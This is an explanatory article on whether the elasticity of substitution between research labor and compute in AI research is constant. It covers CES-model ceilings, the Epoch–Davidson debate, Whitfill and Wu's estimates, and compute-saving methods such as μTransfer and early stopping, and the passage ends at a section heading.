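# Is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in AI research fixed, or does it shift as research is automated?

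## What is the labor–compute elasticity, and why does it matter whether it is constant?

AI research uses two main inputs, labor and compute. Labor is the thinking work of having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, whether a person or an AI system does it. Compute is the processing power that laboratories spend on experiments. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Forecasters care about it because AI systems could make research labor abundant while the supply of chips stays limited. If labor can substitute for compute, AI progress might keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. The research organization Forethought calls this scenario a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Otherwise, the supply of experiments will limit the pace of progress,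 however many AI researchers are at work.

The standard models treat σ as a constant, but a laboratory with a thousand times more labor than it has today would probably do research differently, and that could change σ.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a change to a language model's architecture would make training cheaper. The team has to think of the change, program it, fix bugs and decide which comparison would be informative. It then trains models with and without the change at several sizes, because an algorithm that suits a small model might be bad for a large one, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the plan calls for ten large training runs, the team could use more labor to check the code more thoroughly beforehand, drop weak variants on theoretical grounds, stop failing runs early, and perhaps get by on five.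 It could also train only small models and extrapolate. OpenAI did something similar, according to Forethought, when it found certain properties of GPT-4 highly predictable from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. It is much more doubtful that the team could get by on no runs at all. σ summarizes how much extra labor it takes to give up one more run.

AI systems that do research also need compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts that compute separately, as inference compute, and also separates out the compute used to train the models a company releases. From here on, "research compute" means only the compute used for experiments.

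Economists define the elasticity of substitution, σ, as the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory with σ = 0.5 will raise its compute per researcher by about 5 percent, and one with σ = 2 by about 20 percent. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce one limits output, and substitutes when σ is above 1, where scarcity of one sets no such limit. Many authors instead use ρ (rho), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so complements have a negative ρ. Other papers use these symbols for different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, uses σ for substitution between different research tasks, not between labor and compute.

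### The CES function and its ceiling

Most of the argument runs through one formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, L is research labor, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 on compute. σ is the same at every combination of K and L, hence the name. For simplicity, K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so all three start at 1.

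If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows, because L^ρ is one divided by a growing number. Only αK^ρ remains inside the brackets, so Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) times K. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or a little under 6 times today's pace, when ρ = −0.4, and 0.5^(−5), or 32 times, when ρ = −0.2. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), where σ equals 1 and output keeps rising with labor without a ceiling.

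The table shows the pace of research, as a multiple of today's, for several increases in labor, with compute fixed and α = 0.5.

| σ (ρ) | Labor ×2 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×1,000 | Labor ×100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| 1 (0) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | none |

The column for doubled labor shows that a laboratory with twice as many researchers would speed up by 38 to 41 percent in all three cases, and nobody measures research output finely enough to tell those apart. With a thousand times as much labor, the speedups differ by a factor of six. The response a laboratory could observe from adding researchers is therefore little help in predicting the effect of the much larger increases that matter for the forecast.

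The ceilings also depend on α, the weight on compute, and 0.5 is just a convenient value. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researcher salaries were around a third of the cost of training models. That figure covers more than research, but if α were two thirds, the ceilings would drop to about 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

### Falling returns, a moving σ and a moving α

People who say that labor and compute will become "less substitutable" as AI labor accumulates could be describing any of three events, which the formula distinguishes.

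The most common is a fall in the output elasticity of labor, the percentage gain in output from one percent more labor with compute fixed. In the CES function, it equals (1 − α)L^ρ divided by the expression in square brackets. At today's inputs, with α = 0.5, it is 0.5. After a thousandfold rise in labor at ρ = −0.4, L^ρ falls to 0.063, and the output elasticity falls to 0.063/1.063, or about 0.06. One percent more labor then raises output by about 0.06% instead of 0.5%, but σ is still 0.71.

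The same change would appear in the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues prove that if a firm minimizes its costs, and doubling every input doubles research effort, each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. This is because a cost-minimizing firm buys each input until the last dollar spent on it yields as much as the last dollar spent on any other. Labor's share of research spending would therefore fall from 50 percent to about 6 percent with no change in σ. A falling labor share is consistent with a constant σ below 1, so it is not evidence that σ has fallen.

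A change in σ alters the shape of the function. Suppose labor has grown a thousandfold and labs then find ways of working that raise ρ from −0.4 to −0.2. With the same inputs, output rises from 4.9 to 10.4 times today's pace, labor's share recovers from 6 to 20 percent, and the ceiling on output rises from 5.7 to 32 times today's pace.

A change in α shifts the weight between the inputs without changing σ. If α dropped from 0.5 to 0.25 while ρ stayed at −0.4, the ceiling would also be 32 times today's pace, so a fall in α is easy to confuse with a rise in σ. But with a thousand times as much labor, the lower α gives 20.7 times today's pace, while the higher σ gives 10.4. The larger difference is that a falling α only raises the ceiling, as long as α is above zero and σ is below 1, whereas a σ that reaches 1 removes it.

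### The dispute between Epoch and Davidson

The debate over σ in AI research began without any measurement of it. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, had estimated how quickly software ideas get harder to find. Assuming labor was the only input, they judged a self-sustaining software loop about as likely as not. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* already warned that a labor-only model overstates the case for such a loop if experiments matter and software progress does little to reduce the compute they need. When Epoch's researchers wrote *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used as a guide Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing. They wrote that a value that low would make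 a software-only acceleration fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Epoch AI also notes that, among software fields, AI has seen both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in software, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot show how far labor could replace them, and that evidence this weak cannot rule out a σ of 1 or more.

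Tom Davidson responded to Epoch's argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought. He rounded the manufacturing figure to ρ = −0.4 and interpreted the argument as limiting progress to about six times today's pace. This is a reconstruction, and he says he is unsure where the claim of less than an order of magnitude comes from. A limit on the speed of progress also differs from a limit on its total extent, and deriving one from the other requires a further assumption about how quickly ideas run out.

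Several of Davidson's objections are that manufacturing is the wrong place to look for ρ. Estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they cover adding more workers, never smarter or faster ones. He also infers ρ from the maximum speed that research could reach with abundant labor. After thinking through what that labor could do and talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible and one below thirty times rather doubtful. His best guess is therefore that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This inference rests on judgment about a situation nobody has seen, and Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic can simply accept a low maximum speed.

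He thinks the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference until labor has grown around 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the effect of ρ, because in the table above the results for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 already differ by a factor of three when labor has grown a thousandfold.

All of this could be true of a σ that is constant but higher than manufacturing's. One of Davidson's objections, however, implies that σ would change. He argues that laboratories with abundant AI labor would reorganize research to make good use of it, so a bottleneck that was tight at first would loosen later. He takes the idea from the economist Chad Jones, who proposed it to explain why economies look more flexible over decades than over single years. Davidson suggests that with AI researchers who think fast, the reorganization might take days or weeks. If he is right, a correct estimate of σ made today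 could still mislead forecasters, because the event they are using it to forecast would change σ.

He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) could rise by a factor of 100,000 or more in under a year on fixed hardware, and he does not conclude that an explosion is likely.

Evidence since then has not settled the argument. Whitfill and Wu estimated values of σ from about zero to 2.6, depending on how they defined the compute input, and Cunningham and colleagues call those findings inconclusive. In a 2026 research note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list experiments among the factors that might make an acceleration fizzle, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

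### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu work out what σ implies for a software intelligence explosion. Let A stand for the quality of algorithms. In their model it improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant and F is the CES function. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. With research effort constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ−1), so growth slows over time if φ is below 1 and speeds up by itself if φ is above 1.

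At some date an AI system arrives that can do everything a human researcher does. Labor is then the number of humans plus the number of AI copies that the available inference compute can run, and that number rises in proportion to A. Better algorithms mean more researchers, who find better algorithms. Research compute stays fixed. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on σ:

| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
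|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, F reaches a ceiling where extra copies add nothing, and only A^φ can drive growth. An explosion would then require φ above 1. But in that case a constant number of human researchers would have been enough for an explosion without any AI labor, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ equals 1, labor counts in proportion to its weight, 1 − α, so the loop gets part of the benefit of every new copy. When σ is above 1, enough labor can sustain research by itself, and the weight no longer matters.

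As an invented example, if φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.4 when σ is below 1, 0.8 when σ equals 1, and 1.2 when σ is above 1. Only the last case produces an explosion, although ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three.

The condition for σ below 1 is less certain because the model leaves out the possibility that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson thinks they would, since a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. That would loosen the limit on experiments even if σ stayed constant.

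The conditions describe what happens as L grows without limit relative to K. If σ varies, its value far along that path matters, and its value at today's mix of inputs can mislead. If σ is below 1 today but rises above 1 as labor accumulates, there would be no ceiling. If it starts above 1 and later falls below it, the acceleration would be real at first but then stall. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this kind of outcome when they warn that an acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may not last, because the elasticities behind it can change. They also note that the substitutability of labor and compute controls how fast the return to better AI falls as experiments become the bottleneck.

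Suppose two forecasters agree that σ is 0.71 today and that AI will multiply research labor a thousandfold. The first treats σ as constant and expects progress at 4.9 times today's pace, rising only to 5.3 times with another tenfold increase in labor. The second expects laboratories to meanwhile adopt new research methods with σ = 1, which work no better than the old ones at today's mix of inputs but far better when labor is abundant. This forecaster expects progress at 31.6 times today's pace, rising to 100 times with the next tenfold increase. Economists would say that the first forecaster used the short-run elasticity, which holds research methods fixed, and the second used the long-run elasticity, which allows laboratories to choose or invent new ones. Past data would not easily show which forecaster is right, because Whitfill and Wu's figures end in 2024 and their estimates assume that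 people did all the research until then.

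## What have researchers measured so far?

Whitfill and Wu seem to be the only researchers who have estimated σ for AI research from data. They used data on four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. No laboratory publishes a measure of research output that would show how much it gains from extra staff or chips, so they inferred σ from how the laboratories' purchases changed with prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, so a laboratory that can easily substitute compute for researchers should have shifted its spending heavily toward compute.

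### From cost minimization to a regression

Suppose a laboratory wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost. It pays w for each researcher and r for each unit of research compute, so it minimizes wL + rK while keeping the CES function at its target. At the cheapest mix, the ratio of the two marginal products equals the ratio of the two prices:

[α/(1 − α)] · (K/L)^(−1/σ) = r/w

The exponent comes from differentiating the CES function, because ρ − 1 equals −1/σ. Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives an equation that a researcher can estimate:

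ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(α/(1 − α))

σ is the slope of the line relating the log of compute per researcher to the log of the relative price of researchers. Whitfill and Wu give each firm its own intercept, which removes permanent differences between firms.

They also estimate a second version, because a fixed amount of compute buys fewer informative experiments as models grow. In this version the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments whose compute is a sizable fraction of the largest training run. The number a laboratory can run is E = xK/T, where T is training compute and x is the extrapolation factor. If results carry over perfectly from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one, x is 1,000. Each experiment then costs rT/x. Putting E and its price into the equation above gives

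ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

where the constant absorbs α and x. In practice, the experiments version is the compute version with training compute added as a second explanatory variable.

### Where the numbers come from

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a database on private companies that does not separate researchers from operations and product staff. For training compute, they summed Epoch AI's estimates for each firm's notable models in each year and repeated the previous year's figure when a firm released nothing major.

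Wages were harder to measure. The researchers took total staff costs from financial statements, which covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps from job postings, salary websites, visa records and news reports, assuming that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. For the price of compute, they divided the hourly rental rate of graphics processors at each firm's cloud provider by the amount of calculation the chip can do in an hour. They had to guess which chips each firm was using.

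No data series exists for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it from a single ratio. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. Their tables list 27 firm-year observations, but the year ranges they state for the four firms add up to 25.

### Opposite answers

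The table gives Whitfill and Wu's main estimates and the checks they report. Standard errors are in parentheses. Except in the last row, they allow for the researchers' uncertainty about the data.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
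| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Labor and compute look like strong substitutes when the input is compute, but almost perfect complements when the input is near-frontier experiments. The estimate of σ in the experiments version is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. Two standard errors above the estimate is about 0.7, roughly the manufacturing figure, so the experiments version is compatible with anything from no speedup to a ceiling of five or six times today's pace.

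An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages and headcount stay the same, and a laboratory quadruples both its training compute and its research compute. Compute per researcher rises fourfold in response to a twofold change in relative price, so σ is 2. If the input is measured in near-frontier experiments instead, each one needs four times as much compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before. The laboratory still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is 0. Its spending on compute doubles in both calculations, which differ only in whether the price of the input fell or rose.

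In the post version of their article, Whitfill and Wu wrote that they would choose the experiments version if they had to. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed enormously. They admitted that this reasoning is far from conclusive, because an extra variable can make the bias worse when both versions are wrong. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, but they did not move far toward that view. In the later paper, they repeat the argument about adding training compute but also note that the compute version has relatively better data. They state no preference there because it is not obvious which version is correct.

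Davidson objects to using near-frontier experiments as the input. In his article for Forethought, he notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is a good objection to a σ near zero with a fixed x, but it is weaker if laboratories got better at extrapolating from small runs over the same period.

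The compute version has its own weakness, which is that its finding of strong substitutes depends on how chips are priced. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 (fifth row of the table). They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling. That ceiling would be distant, at around 325 times today's pace if the two inputs have equal weight. The standard error is 0.12, so the true value could also easily be 1 or slightly more.

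### What could be wrong with the estimates

The assumption about research compute is the most damaging. If K is always a third of T, then E equals x/3 for every laboratory in every year, and only headcount could respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their experiments estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The model also requires the coefficients on relative price and training compute to add up to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate the two separately but report only the first, so readers cannot tell from their tables whether the data meet that condition.

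Whitfill and Wu also assume a doubtful ratio of experiment compute to final training compute, one to three. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one. The figures may differ partly because the 90 percent includes all training that did not directly feed into a released model.

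The estimates of training compute are probably far too low as well. A reader of the post calculated that the method gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10^25 operations of research compute for 2023 and 2024, which would have cost around $30 million. OpenAI's reported spending on research compute was about $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that such an error changes only the constant if it is unrelated to relative prices. That is correct for the compute version, but the shortfall may well have grown as laboratories expanded and compute became cheaper. In that case, the true σ in the compute version would be higher than 2.58.

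The derivation also assumes that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they like at the going price. But a company that doubles its staff in a year has to find, train and manage the new people, so an extra researcher costs more than the wage. Chip buyers, meanwhile, may get bulk discounts. Another reader of the post guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by half, while doubling its chips would raise it by 18 percent. If so, a cost-minimizing firm would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent more on research compute than on salaries in 2024, $1 billion against $700 million. Whitfill accepted that hiring costs could bias the estimate of σ, especially if they rose during the rapid expansion after 2021.

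Another difficulty is that prices and purchases may share a cause. If AI research becomes more productive for some unrelated reason, laboratories may both bid up salaries and give each researcher more compute, and in the regression the extra compute would look like a response to the higher salaries. Whitfill and Wu try to avoid this by using only the wage variation that follows local pay for skilled workers, which an AI company has little influence over. The results barely change, but local pay strongly predicts relative prices only in the compute version. In the experiments version, it falls just short of the usual threshold for a reliable instrument.

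Finally, the model treats all labor as identical. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one rather than its median one, and their median answer was six times. If the quality of staff improved along with wages, ignoring it would pull the estimates of σ toward 1 in both versions. More importantly, a headcount cannot show whether smarter or faster researchers would substitute for compute better than additional researchers do.

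### Can these data show whether σ is constant?

Whitfill and Wu estimate a single σ for the whole decade, so they assume it is constant rather than testing whether it is. The closest thing to a test is their check on the years since 2020, where the compute version gives 1.49, compared with 2.58 for the full sample. This is weak evidence that σ is falling, because the standard errors are above 0.6 and the full sample includes the later years. A proper comparison would set the years since 2020 against the eleven earlier observations, which come only from DeepMind and OpenAI. If each group had a standard error of about 0.6, σ would have to differ between them by roughly 1.8 to be distinguishable from chance. A rise from 0.71 to 1 would be enough to remove the ceiling on research, but it is only about a sixth of that difference.

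Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the observations as independent. The four firms buy chips in the same market, compete for the same people, and scaled up at the same time, so the 27 observations are closer to one history than to 27 separate experiments. Whitfill and Wu also mention a check on data after 2022 but do not tabulate it, and a sample that small would add little evidence.

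More data of the same kind would have another problem, which is that a change in α can look like a high σ. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and σ = 2.58 with a constant α, compute per researcher rises 380-fold and the ratio of spending on compute to spending on researchers rises 38-fold. A laboratory with σ = 1 would produce the same figures if α rose from 3 to 54 percent, because with σ = 1 the spending ratio equals α/(1 − α). A smaller increase in α would still inflate the estimate of σ. The regression cannot separate the two explanations unless data other than prices show how α changed.

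The experiments version assumes that x is fixed, and Whitfill and Wu note that its value does not affect their estimate under that assumption. But x could change, because getting more information out of small runs is one of the main ways research methods could adapt to scarce compute. If x rose over the decade as compute became cheaper, and σ is below 1, the regression would underestimate σ. Some of the apparent difficulty of substituting between labor and compute could then be progress in extrapolation that the model omits.

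It is also unclear whether the estimates describe the short run or the long run. Each observation pairs a year's inputs with the same year's prices, which suggests a short-run response. But most of the variation in the data comes from a decade-long trend, and laboratories had plenty of time to change how they worked over that period. The compute version relies mainly on that trend, so its estimate is probably closer to a long-run elasticity. The experiments version adds training compute to the regression, which absorbs most of the trend and leaves the smaller deviations around it, so its estimate is more like a short-run elasticity. This could explain part of the gap between 2.58 and −0.10, although the one-third assumption makes it impossible to know how much.

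Compute also became more abundant relative to researchers from 2014 to 2024, whereas forecasters care about automation, which would have the opposite effect. If σ is constant, the same value applies in both cases. If it varies with the mix of inputs, data from that decade are weak evidence about its value under automation. In the discussion of the post, Whitfill agreed that σ might not be constant, and that this is a problem both for estimating it and for extrapolating from the estimate.

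### What researchers expect from more compute or more labor

Another way to learn about σ is to ask AI researchers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". The magazine takes this as evidence that a shortage of compute limits laboratories more than a shortage of researchers does. The quoted speedup implies an average output elasticity of compute of about 0.7 over the tenfold increase.

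Spending data give a similar number. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75 percent and use 0.67 as compute's output elasticity. They assume σ = 1 as a baseline case, which cuts the returns to AI research labor by a factor of three and brings all their estimates of those returns below the level needed for a software intelligence explosion.

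Both figures show that compute is valuable at today's mix of inputs, but an output elasticity is not an elasticity of substitution. Combining them in the CES function tells us little about σ, because small changes in either figure change the result a lot. If ten times the compute gives a fivefold speedup, σ is about 1.75 when α is 0.59, about 1.1 when α is 0.67, and about 0.8 when α is 0.75. The fivefold speedup is also only a Gemini researcher's offhand guess, qualified with "maybe". Had the guess been fourfold, σ would be about 0.8 when α is 0.67.

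Questions about abundant labor are closer to what forecasters need. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster if AI systems supplied plentiful research labor, and they emphasized how uncertain they were. If those speeds are the most that unlimited labor could achieve, and the inputs have equal weight, they correspond to a σ between 0.5 and 0.81. The implied σ would be higher if the researchers had a large but limited amount of labor in mind. None of them had experienced such conditions, and their guesses include whatever changes in method each person imagined, so the implied σ is closer to a long-run elasticity than to a short-run one.

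In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence on each parameter that matters for self-improving AI. For the substitutability of labor and experimental compute, they list only Whitfill and Wu's work and call the evidence "inconclusive," a judgment that carries particular weight because Whitfill and Wu are among the coauthors. Besides data quality, they point out that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs get larger. Whitfill and Wu's estimate is 2.58 or −0.10 depending on the answer. No newer estimate seems to have appeared. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labor, and leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work.

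## What can a laboratory do with more labor and the same compute?

Spending data have not settled how well labor can replace compute in AI research. But researchers already replace compute with labor in several specific ways, and they have measured how much compute some of these save.

### Tuning a large model through a small one

Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. An important one is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) change at each step. Researchers can find good settings by training the model many times with different ones, but this takes too much compute for the largest models. Laboratories instead tune small models and hope the best settings also work for the large ones.

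By default, settings tuned on a small model often don't carry over to a larger one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that the best learning rate can shift by roughly a factor of ten as a simple network grows from 256 to 8,192 units wide. The shift occurs because each layer adds up many terms, and the size of the sum depends on how many there are. The sum of n random terms with mean zero typically grows like √n, so a multiplier that keeps the sum stable has to shrink like 1/√n. The best multiplier is therefore different at every n, but if researchers write it as a/√n and tune a, they get nearly the same answer at every large n and can find it at a moderate n with less compute.

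The paper applies this reasoning to every part of a network. Its rules, called the maximal update parametrization (μP), specify how initial weights and learning rates should change with the network's width, n. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the hidden layers' learning rate is proportional to 1/n. A team that follows the rules can tune a small proxy model and copy the settings to the large one, a procedure called μTransfer.

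The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text). The researchers cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a proxy with 40 million parameters. They trained the proxy 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost this fraction of one full training run:

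40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

The table compares this with other ways of trying the same 467 settings.

| Model and training length | Cost, in full training runs of the large model |
|---|---|
| Large model, 300 billion tokens | 467 |
| Large model, 4 or 16 billion tokens | 10.9 |
| Proxy model, 4 or 16 billion tokens | 0.065 |

The proxy search uses about 7,200 times less compute than the full search. A factor of 168 comes from the smaller model and a factor of 43 from the shorter runs. This overstates the practical gain, because a laboratory without the proxy would try a few settings or guess rather than train a large model 467 times.

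*Tensor Programs V* also compares the two approaches at equal compute, on a translation task. The compute used for five trials of the full model was enough for 64 trials of a proxy a quarter as wide. With the proxy, the median search improved only slightly, from 35.00 to 35.33 on BLEU, a standard translation score, but the 25th-percentile search improved from 33.62 to 35.27.

The tuned GPT-3 model performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which was twice its size. However, the tuned model also used a different attention mechanism and higher numerical precision, and the researchers mistakenly retrained their baseline without the new attention mechanism. Some of the improvement may come from those differences.

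Most of the labor in μTransfer was mathematical, and later teams can reuse the result with little effort. The compute saving also depended on this work. When the researchers copied settings from small translation and language models without the μP rules, training became unstable and failed.

μTransfer has limits, and recent work has found more of them. *Tensor Programs V* already reported that settings meant to prevent overfitting do not transfer well. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that μP alone does not carry the learning rate over to other batch sizes or training lengths. After adding rules for both, they tuned a model with 50 million parameters and transferred the settings to a run with about 600 times as much compute. Choosing separate settings for each type of module made training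 2.3 times faster at the small scale but only 1.32 times faster at the large one. The settings still helped, but a small experiment would have greatly overstated by how much.

Other limits concern depth and training length. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP worked across widths for image models but failed on a substantially deeper model. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer and corrected for this with a cube-root rule.

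In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an extended version of μTransfer works at larger scale. They trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For comparison, they found the best learning rates for models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula to them. The learning rates from the formula produced better models than those from μTransfer.

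The search for the formula took about 90 percent as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model, assuming that the researchers tried all seven learning rates at all four model sizes and that compute is proportional to total parameters. That is far more than the 7 percent in the GPT-3 case, but one formula can be used for many later models.

### Choosing runs and stopping them early

A laboratory can also use labor to get more information from each run. One standard technique, successive halving, starts many runs and repeatedly drops the worst. Suppose a team has 64 candidate settings. It trains all of them for 1/64 of the full length, discards the worse half, doubles the training length of the rest, and repeats until one candidate has trained in full. If each surviving run resumes from its last saved state, the first round uses as much compute as one full run, and each of the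 other six uses half as much. The total is four full runs' worth of compute, compared with 64 for training every candidate in full.

Learning-curve prediction also shortens runs, by fitting a curve to the early part of training and extrapolating it. Zhou and colleagues trained their small models on about 120 billion tokens and extrapolated the results to 500 billion with the formula

loss = L₀ + A/D^γ

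Here the loss measures the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data, and L₀, A and γ are fitted constants. This saved about three-quarters of the compute that full-length runs would have needed. Keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up helped, because a single run then also shows the result for every shorter length. Under the older cosine schedule, the learning rate depends on when training is due to end.

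Both techniques fail when early results are misleading. The GPT-3 model tuned with μTransfer seemed to be behind its baseline midway through training and overtook it only after the learning rate had fallen. A rule that stopped whichever run was behind at the halfway point would have discarded the model that finished ahead.

Supervising runs more closely saves less compute. In the GPT-3 search, 101 of the 467 proxy runs diverged. Stopping all of them at the first step would have saved at most 26 percent of the search compute.

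Labor can also improve the choice of the next run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that random search was very inefficient when they tuned many settings at once, because small changes could make training diverge. But results improved fairly steadily as the settings got closer to the best ones, so it worked much better to search by making small changes to the best settings already found.

### Predicting results without running the experiment

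A predictor that uses little compute could replace some experiments. In architecture search, where researchers look for better network designs, they can use a surrogate benchmark. They train a sample of designs once, fit a statistical model to the results, and use it to estimate how well other designs would perform. Each estimate takes almost no compute, so training the sample is worthwhile if researchers want to evaluate many similar designs. The estimates are unreliable for kinds of network that were not in the sample.

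*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides something similar for training data. The researchers trained 1,050 language models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and released them so that others can test new ways of predicting results without repeating the training. They also found that a better measurement can save compute. Small models often get too few test questions right for a useful comparison, so the researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, even when it chose a different one. On several benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, small experiments could then correctly predict more than 80 percent of the time which of two datasets would produce the better large model, using 0.01 percent of the large model's compute.

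An AI system could also save compute by reading research proposals and forecasting which ones will work. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and testing an idea takes one run. Without a forecast, a laboratory needs ten runs per success. If the forecaster approves 80 percent of the good ideas and rejects 80 percent of the bad ones, the laboratory tests eight good ideas and 18 bad ones out of every 100, or about 3.3 runs per success. A perfect forecaster would reduce this to one, so if the laboratory still tests every idea before using it, even unlimited labor spent on forecasting can reduce the runs per success by at most a factor of ten.

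The forecaster also has to learn from past experiments, so its accuracy would probably fall as research moved away from ideas people had already tried.

### Faster code

Programmers can make the same experiment run faster on the same chips. Much of this work is on kernels, the low-level programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. FlashAttention, for example, reduces the time and energy a model needs without changing the number of arithmetic operations, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. This work suits a laboratory that has added programmers but not compute, because a programmer can often test a kernel without training a model to completion.

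METR measured how much AI agents could speed up NanoGPT, a small language-model training program that volunteers compete to make faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, based on interviews with contributors. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on inference and test runs. The result for agents comes from a single run.

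If the human rate applied to a frontier laboratory's code, labor would be cheap compared with the compute it saved. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so a 1 percent speedup would have saved it about $10 million. A speedup at that scale surely costs more than the human rate implies, because the code runs across thousands of chips and specialists have already worked on it. The hardware also limits the gain, because a program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double its speed unless someone changes the calculation.

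### Better data and better use of finished models

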